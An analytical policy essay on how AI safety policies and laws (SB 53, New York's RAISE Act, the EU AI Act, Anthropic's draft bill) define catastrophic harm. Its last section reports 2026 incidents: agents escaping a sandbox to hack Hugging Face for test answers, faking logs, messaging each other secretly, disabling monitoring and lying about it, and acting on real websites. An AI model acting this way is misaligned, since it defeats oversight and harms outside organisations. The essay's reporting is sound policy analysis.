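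Anthropic (2026) included offensive cyber operations among the four catastrophic risks in its June proposal for regulating AI, although its voluntary policy has no separate threshold for them. Its draft federal bill uses a figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic uses "catastrophic" more broadly when it addresses legislators than when it sets its own priorities. This need not be inconsistent, since a company may reasonably want the law to cover more than its most urgent concerns, but readers can't assume that a claim about "catastrophic risk" in one of its documents applies to another.

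None of this shows that the new wording weakened an existing safeguard. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic kept all its current protections. Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level, which they consider a real loss. But its stated reason was that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and that reason would apply under any definition of catastrophe.

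### Whether to leave the term open

A company that sets no minimum number of deaths avoids having to make predictions more precise than it can support. Nobody can say whether a model's advice would lead to 900 deaths or 3,000, so a threshold of 1,000 would lead to arguments about forecasts that no one can check. A number could also distract staff from dangers that are hard to measure in deaths, such as an AI system that sabotages the training of its successors.

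Precise thresholds can also give companies a reason not to declare that a model has reached them. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy created this incentive by attaching such demanding measures to some thresholds. Vague terms don't remove the incentive, and they make it easier to avoid the declaration without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's experience with another threshold supports its preference for flexibility. In February 2026 it defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research as two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. It revised this in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But the difficulty was in measuring AI progress and deciding how much of it to attribute to AI itself. Deaths are much easier to define than AI progress, though no easier to predict.

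The main argument for a number is that outsiders need one to check a company's claims. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It publishes regular risk reports, but it requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic is "grading its own homework". An outside reviewer would help, but DeepMind's reviewers found they could not begin until they had settled what the company was claiming to prevent.

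The definition of catastrophic harm matters more when a policy relies on claims about outcomes. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, testers had to judge whether a model could significantly help people with basic training make certain weapons. If it could, a specified set of protections applied, and nobody needed to agree on a death toll. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has instead recommended that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Like DeepMind's safety case, this is a claim about outcomes, and nobody can judge it without knowing which outcomes count. Version 3.0 therefore relies more on the term "catastrophic harm" but leaves its meaning open.

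An approximate benchmark would solve most of the problem without false precision. Anthropic already has one for new chemical and biological weapons, so a reviewer can judge whether an attack might be as bad as COVID-19 without estimating its exact death toll. The policy has no such comparison for known weapons or sabotage. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave "thousands of deaths" only as an example, but readers could still tell from it that 51 casualties fell short and that a catastrophe did not have to threaten humanity's survival.

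## How laws turn a definition into a trigger

A legal definition of catastrophe has no effect until legislators attach it to a duty or a power. AI laws and bills use four such triggers, which determine whom the law covers, which dangers developers must assess, which events they must report, and when someone may block a model. Legislators can use the same casualty figure for more than one trigger.

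Whether a law covers an AI developer seldom depends on how many people its models could hurt. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are large enough. They must publish their safety rules even if none of their models could hurt 50 people. The casualty figure matters when they decide which dangers those rules have to address.

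### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI model that committed a serious or violent felony by itself. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The analysis gives no number of deaths for "mass casualties".

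SB 1047 required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of it, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown, but only if harm had already occurred or there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

The committee argued for the bill partly by citing a much larger danger, human extinction. Its summary opened with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of extinction, and it called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that threat. This makes some sense, because a rule that holds back models capable of mass casualties also holds back models capable of killing everyone. But people could argue about extinction for months without discussing what the bill would do about a $500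 million cyberattack. Wiener later said at a July 2025 hearing that the debate had little to do with the bill's contents and that some people on both sides had made it sound bigger than it was, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

This confusion doesn't seem to have caused the veto. In the passages of his message that the committee later quoted, Newsom objected to regulating models based on their size and cost, and did not dispute the meaning of mass casualties. He wrote that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting.

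### From 100 to 50

SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, set a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. In July 2025, the risk had to involve the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), but by September the threshold had dropped to 50.

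Nobody involved has publicly explained why the figure fell from 100 to 50. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, reminded Wiener of their shared Jewish belief that every life is sacred and told him that a hundred "seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, recalled, "We had to pick a number." When the newspaper asked why the bill had changed and who had made the individual edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer. The most likely explanation is that somebody halved the figure in response to Bauer-Kahan's objection. There is no sign that anyone based either figure on evidence about past disasters or hospital capacity.

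The newspaper links the change to the amendments of 5 September, but a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) already gives the figure as 50 for the version of 2 September. The change may therefore have come from the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which amended the bill on 29 August after deliberating in secret.

Halving the number made the definition broader, but legislators narrowed it in other ways over the same summer.

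| Part of the definition | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property, excluding lost share value |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries out an attack or assists in one | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
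| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

Suppose terrorists use a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and release it in ten cities on ten different days, seriously injuring 12 people each time. The July version would have counted this as one scheme with 120 casualties. The final version would probably count it as ten incidents, none of which reaches the threshold of 50. Or suppose hackers direct a model step by step while it disables a hospital network, and 200 patients die. The July version covered models that assist in a cyberattack, but the final version excludes this attack because people supervised the model. Comparing only the casualty thresholds in the two versions would therefore give the mistaken impression that the definition had become stricter.

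The figure of 50 may last a long time. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the statute doesn't require it to review that figure.

### What the definition requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, treats a danger as catastrophic only if the same incident would meet two conditions. The harm must exceed the casualty or damage threshold, and the model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to set drug doses, and an error seriously injures 80 patients in one night. That is well above the casualty threshold of 50, but SB 53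 doesn't treat the danger as catastrophic because the model did none of these things.

Many summaries leave out the conduct. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gives the full definition, but its opening synopsis shortens it to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which also omits serious injuries. The summary by MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, mentions the injuries but not the deaths. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary includes the conduct but lists it as an alternative to the harm. A hospital lawyer who relied on either of the last two summaries could wrongly conclude that the dosing error fell under SB 53.

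The exclusions near the end of the definition can leave out even very large harms. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, or from the federal government's lawful activity. A lawful military operation using an AI model could therefore kill thousands without falling under the definition. Harm that a model causes together with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. A fall in share prices is not property damage, so a market crash that an AI system set off could wipe out $5 trillion without meeting the financial test.

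Sudden extinction would meet the casualty test if it came from one of the listed kinds of conduct. A gradual and permanent loss of human control might never meet it, because it may involve no single incident and few injuries. Legislators did not build the law around existential catastrophes, and its definition covers only some of them.

In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener what the bill could prevent that might "destroy the human race". He named weapons, attacks on the banking system and the electric grid, and large-scale cybercrime. He added that models had tried to get children to kill themselves, which "may or may not" fall under the bill's definitions. Dixon called these great examples, and neither of them remarked that she had asked about extinction while he had listed mass-casualty events, an economic disaster and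 individual deaths. The difference probably had no effect, since the bill's duties would have been the same under any of those descriptions, and the committee approved it by 12 votes to 1.

The difference could matter under another part of the law, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company announces that its new model poses no catastrophic risk, meaning it can't threaten civilisation, when its own tests suggest it could help someone poison 200 people. The statement would be false under the statute's definition even though it is true under the company's. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court would have to decide whether the company's usage was reasonable. This is one reason for companies to keep separate compliance documents.

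### What developers must report

Frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
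- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The figure of 50 applies only where the text mentions catastrophic risk. If a stolen or uncontrolled model causes even one injury, such as a broken arm, the developer must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

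These definitions have a gap that has little to do with whether the threshold is 50 or 100. Suppose police arrest a man who has made a biological weapon with a model's help but hasn't used it. Nobody has stolen the weights, nobody has been harmed, and the model did what its user asked, so the case doesn't fit any of the four kinds. If he had released the weapon and injured 30 people, it would still be unclear whether a catastrophic risk had "materialised", since the statute defines that as a risk of more than 50 casualties. Yet the committee's September analysis uses the discovery that a model helped develop a bioweapon as an example of what developers must report immediately. The committee seems to have thought the definition covered more than its wording does.

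The July version had required developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights, including thefts that hurt nobody. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. A theft is therefore an early warning, and the warning loses much of its value if the developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone is injured.

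The newspaper also divided SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million by 50 to get $20,000 per life. This was a mistake, because the fine is for breaking the law's disclosure and reporting rules or failing to follow one's own published framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. As Wiener told the July hearing, there is "no new liability for harms". A company that met all these duties would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model contributed to 500 deaths, although victims might be able to sue under other laws.

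### A higher number and an earlier warning

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. They borrowed the term "critical harm" from SB 1047 and set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December with that definition still in it.

The New York act's casualty threshold was twice California's, but its reporting trigger was more sensitive. Developers had to report a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the theft or escape of a model could qualify before anyone got hurt. If thieves had copied a model and done nothing with it, the developer would probably have had to report the theft to New York but not to California. The act also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of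 critical harm, a rule that SB 53 lacks. The San Francisco Public Press reported maximum fines of $30 million for repeat offences.

In March 2026, New York amended the act to use California's term and its figure of more than 50 people. Companies now work with one definition in both states, which removes a source of confusion. But the lower number alone doesn't show whether New York's law became stricter, because that also depends on what happens when a risk or incident meets the definition.

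### Laws without a death count

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU's market, and can spread at scale. The effect can come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require deaths, so discrimination by a widely used model could qualify.

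The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. California's expert working group, quoted in the committee's September analysis, notes that EU regulators can also consider other evidence, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The number of users is a sensible measure of how far a fault could spread, but not of how many people it would kill.

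A "serious incident" under the EU act can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health. It can also be serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents, and the European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither step requires officials to forecast casualties. This gives officials more discretion and leaves companies less certain about when they will use it.

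"Systemic" also has competing meanings. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses the word for the effects of widespread reliance on AI, including job losses, market concentration and copyright infringement. The report classes biological attacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, but both can be systemic risks under the EU act.

A bill in the US Congress defines what developers may not build instead of counting casualties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of the "precursor" traits it lists, as Reason reported in November. Nobody would have to show that a system was likely to kill anyone, which suits a danger that may give no warning. The difficulty is in choosing the traits. Reason argued that the ban would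 criminalise AI that already exists, so a bill aimed at the worst outcome might apply to systems that pose no such threat.

### The same number as a limit on government

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls.

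The figures are the same as California's, but the list of causes is shorter. If Politico's account of the list is complete, helping to prepare an imminent nerve gas attack would not be grounds for blocking a model, however many people the attack might kill.

Independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models and report any imminent risk of a listed kind to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would then have to petition a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

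The draft drew criticism from people who usually want more regulation of AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. It would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get.

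Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would lack the power to set standards for them or for safe models. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does approve of the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, which he considers improvements on a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act.

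Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had asked what the company's June proposals would look like as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill, and that a weak first draft gives negotiators a weak starting point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the draft. Cimino conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough".

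One reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a government that can block models on its own authority can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim himself sees the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. But a judge could guard against abuse without an imminence requirement, while giving some weight to the evaluators' findings.

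SB 1047, which Encode supported, had already limited shutdown orders to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. But SB 1047 separately required developers to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the court order was a backup. In the reported draft, the court order is the main way to stop a release.

### What the headlines counted

In the reported draft, serious injuries count as much as deaths. TechSpot's headline included both. The summary of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) used the phrase "killing or injuring" more than 50 people, and omitting "seriously" makes the test sound easier to meet.

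Other outlets made the test sound harder to meet by describing casualties as deaths. KFBK News Radio did this in the headline *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026). So did Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model...*, where the rest of the headline mentioned only the killing of over 50 people and left out the financial test. An imminent cyberattack that threatened to kill three hospital patients and seriously injure 60 would meet the draft's casualty test, but readers of those headlines would think it fell far short.

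In Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, only the power to block a model depends on the casualty and damage figures. The evaluations would take place whether or not anyone expected casualties. The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* contains a different mistake, because it implies that the whole bill depends on those figures.

Coverage of SB 53 mixed in larger categories of harm. One San Francisco Public Press article referred to "catastrophic outcomes", described a think tank as studying "existential risk" to civilisation, and called the statutory harm a "mass-casualty event". All three phrases are defensible where they appear, but a reader could easily think they mean the same thing. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) avoided this confusion simply by using "catastrophic risk" in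 its subheading and giving the casualty and damage figures in its first sentence.

The loose wording probably had little effect on the dispute. Calvin and Hashim objected to the court procedure, the evaluators and the loss of state powers, and their complaints would stand whether the figure were 20 or 200. Cimino's promised revision also concerned state powers. The headlines may have misled the public mainly by making the number seem like the most important part of the bill.

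### Why 50 can be both low and high

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for the word "catastrophic", but it makes sense for disclosure, because a developer that assesses a danger that turns out to be negligible has only wasted some staff time. Astronomers could reasonably respond to asteroid 2024 YR4 at a 1% chance of impact for the same reason. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to California's legislators that SB 53 would make companies plan for speculative misuse instead of demonstrable harm. Its objection to the definition was mainly that it didn't make clear how likely a harm had to be. The lower casualty figure can't have added much to the planning burden, since most weapons that could injure 60 people could also injure 110.

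A threshold of more than 50 casualties looks high as a condition for intervention because people compare it with other safety rules instead of with the end of the world. In January 2024 the US aviation regulator grounded about 170 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft after a panel blew out of one in flight, although nobody died. An official who had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties before blocking an AI model would have much less freedom to act than the aviation regulator had.

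The threshold also affects smaller dangers differently in SB 53 and Anthropic's draft. SB 53 imposes no duty to assess a danger to 40 people, but it doesn't stop anyone from acting on that danger under another law. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model "only if" the risk exceeded the threshold, and would prevent states from suspending models on their own. If a model posed an imminent, well-documented danger to 40 people, there might then be no authority with the power to block it.

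Requiring harm to be imminent causes more trouble with the most severe risks. A pathogen engineered with a model's advice might not be released until a year after the model gave it, and a model that sabotaged the training of its successors might not cause damage until years later. Either could be far worse than a cyberattack expected next week, but only the cyberattack would clearly pass the test.

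Suppose that blocking a model for some months would harm the public as much as 10 deaths would, and that it would certainly prevent the feared event. If the event would kill 51 people, blocking is justified if the event's probability is above 10 ÷ 51, or about 20%. If it would kill a million, a probability of one in 100,000 is enough. A law with one casualty threshold and one standard of imminence requires about the same certainty in both cases. Judges might choose to accept weaker evidence of a greater danger, but the reported draft does not instruct them to.

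The broad category could do harm here because it applies a single standard of proof to 51 casualties and the death of everyone. Congress could keep the word "catastrophic" and avoid this problem by requiring imminence for smaller dangers and accepting a lower probability, or a longer delay, for dangers that threaten millions.

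## What the incidents of 2026 triggered

In 2026, officials could compare these legal definitions with real events. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into other organisations' computers and acted on real websites without permission. Four of the best-known cases caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

### Four incidents

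In July, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, some agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour for the evaluator METR, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents wanted the test answers and had accessed five customer datasets.

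A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. He raised it in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The article's headline adds that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

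In the third case, a government laboratory, the UK's AI Security Institute, gave agents a security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The institute said no harm resulted.

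In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. These actions are separate from four earlier incidents in which, according to Anthropic, testers told Claude it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

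| Incident | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Meets California's figure? | Fits California's reporting duty? | Serious incident in the EU? | What was reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | None | Five customer datasets accessed, limited financial loss | No | Arguably, as deception of the developer | Possibly | Hugging Face and OpenAI told the public in July. Any filing in California is confidential. |
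| Medicare portal, June | None reported | Non-public files accessed | No | Unlikely on the known facts | Unlikely | Australia's government learned of it in September. Any filing in California is confidential. |
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5, July | None | None, according to the institute | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | The institute told the public in August. Any filing in California is confidential. |
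| Claude on real websites, disclosed in October | None reported | Minimal, according to Anthropic | No | Unlikely on the known facts | Unlikely | Anthropic published a report in October. Any filing in California is confidential. |

The last column can't be fully settled, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. The absence of a public report therefore doesn't show that a company filed nothing. Companies also have a second confidential channel. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office, explains that large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. OpenAI could have discussed the escape in one of these summaries, but the public can't check.

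The European column is uncertain for a different reason. A single serious injury would meet the EU threshold, but there were none. The best argument for including the Hugging Face break-in would be that it seriously harmed property, or that it breached data-protection law if the datasets contained personal information about Europeans. Nothing public shows that they did. The other three incidents mainly affected organisations outside the EU. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. That incident may be a better test of the EU threshold.

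### The one reporting rule that might have applied

California requires developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which count only if someone was hurt or something was damaged. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore concentrates on the fourth, which it divides into three conditions: the model deceived its developer, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and there is evidence of increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena found that the break-in arguably met the first two conditions, but that the third was much harder to show.

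The state took a firmer position on 10 August, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

Both opinions came before METR published its findings on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena had pointed out that no public account explained whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. METR then found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left secret messages for each other, which makes the first condition look much easier to meet. The second was probably met as well, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower.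 KQED also described the duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which omits the deception rule.

The figure of 50 casualties matters only for the third condition, which requires someone to decide whether an event that injured nobody is evidence of a greater chance of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anyone would find that hard to judge within the 15 days that developers have to report. Arnold and Llerena considered the break-in "quite attenuated" from an event on that scale, but the financial test gives the opposite view some support. Hundreds of agents cooperating to enter another company's systems is poor evidence that a model will injure 50 people, but rather better evidence that one could carry out a cyberattack that causes very expensive damage.

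A fifth case comes closer to the deception rule than any of the four in the table. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied having weakened the monitoring. The agent deceived its developer about the developer's own monitoring, apparently in ordinary use. Whether OpenAI had to report this would still depend on what it implied about a possible mass-casualty event or billion-dollar loss.

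The Claude cases fit the rule less well. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test "a severe form of dishonesty", but the model had deceived outsiders, and the rule covers only deception of the developer. The false police tip also deceived outsiders. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and if Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, the reporting duty would not apply to any of its conduct.

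Lowering the casualty figure, even to one death or serious injury, would therefore not have made any of these incidents a catastrophe. The conditions attached to the figure mattered more in these cases. The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher casualty figure, but it might well have covered the Hugging Face break-in because its reporting rule required neither deception nor injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident too.

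### What authorities acted on

None of the main enforcement actions of 2026 depended on a casualty figure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under a law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists both grounds at the top but does not list SB 53 there.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Under the unfair-practices law, the central question is whether OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair or misleading. Public nuisance requires interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share, but those people need not be injured. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic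 and irreversible loss of control". Their warning makes the case sound more urgent, but Bonta doesn't have to prove that such a catastrophe was likely.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If the court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the penalty would be $5 billion. The order to change OpenAI's testing may matter more than either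 sum.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also used consumer-protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it ask about an incident before anyone has been hurt.

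The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December. It had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Its power to restrict models and fine their developers took effect on 2 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU's broad definition of systemic risk may not help much, because the exemption would depend on where the model was used, not on how much harm it did.

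The strongest of the four interventions came first and was not a response to any of the four incidents. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed the models back on 1 July. Export-control law lets officials act on grounds of national security and foreign policy without estimating how many people a product might kill.

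Lawfare discusses the withdrawal together with an executive order from the same month. The order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government up to 30 days' access to top models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials could evidently act quickly without a casualty threshold, but outsiders have no stated standard for judging whether they acted too early or too late.

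### Missed warnings or a division of labour

On one reading of these events, casualty thresholds make governments miss signs that developers are losing control. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", but the state's emergency office thought OpenAI had no duty to report it. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the danger until they have the information a report would contain. Existing laws put these steps in the wrong order, because a developer has to answer that question before the duty to report begins.

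On the other reading, California never meant SB 53 to cover such incidents alone. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Consumer-protection and nuisance law were available for the rest, and Bonta used them four months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Newsom's office said SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. OpenAI now wants the law strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

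The second reading is convincing on punishment and court orders, but much less convincing on warnings. Bonta announced his investigation in September, after Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had all published accounts. In November he was still complaining that OpenAI had given him little beyond public information in response to his subpoenas, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. A lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened, while METR's quicker report left gaps because the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded.

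When consumer-protection law is the main way to deal with these incidents, prosecutors also have a weaker case against a developer that says little about its testing, because a claim of deception depends on what a company has promised. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about voluntary disclosure, which exposes companies that volunteer information to more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

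A broader reporting duty would not have solved everything either. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. However, Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. In the Medicare case, a confidential report to California might never have reached Australia, since the statute provides for sharing reports with the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra, so an earlier warning might not have brought an equally early response.

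Four incidents are too few to establish how well any of these laws work. They involve only two main developers, and they are public because somebody detected and disclosed them. At least two happened in tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary use. Sources also differ on basic facts. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days according to California's complaint, but six according to the Washington Examiner. No court has ruled on the California suit. Nobody was hurt, so the cases can't show whether it matters if a threshold is 50 casualties or 100, which an incident with 70 serious injuries would test much better.

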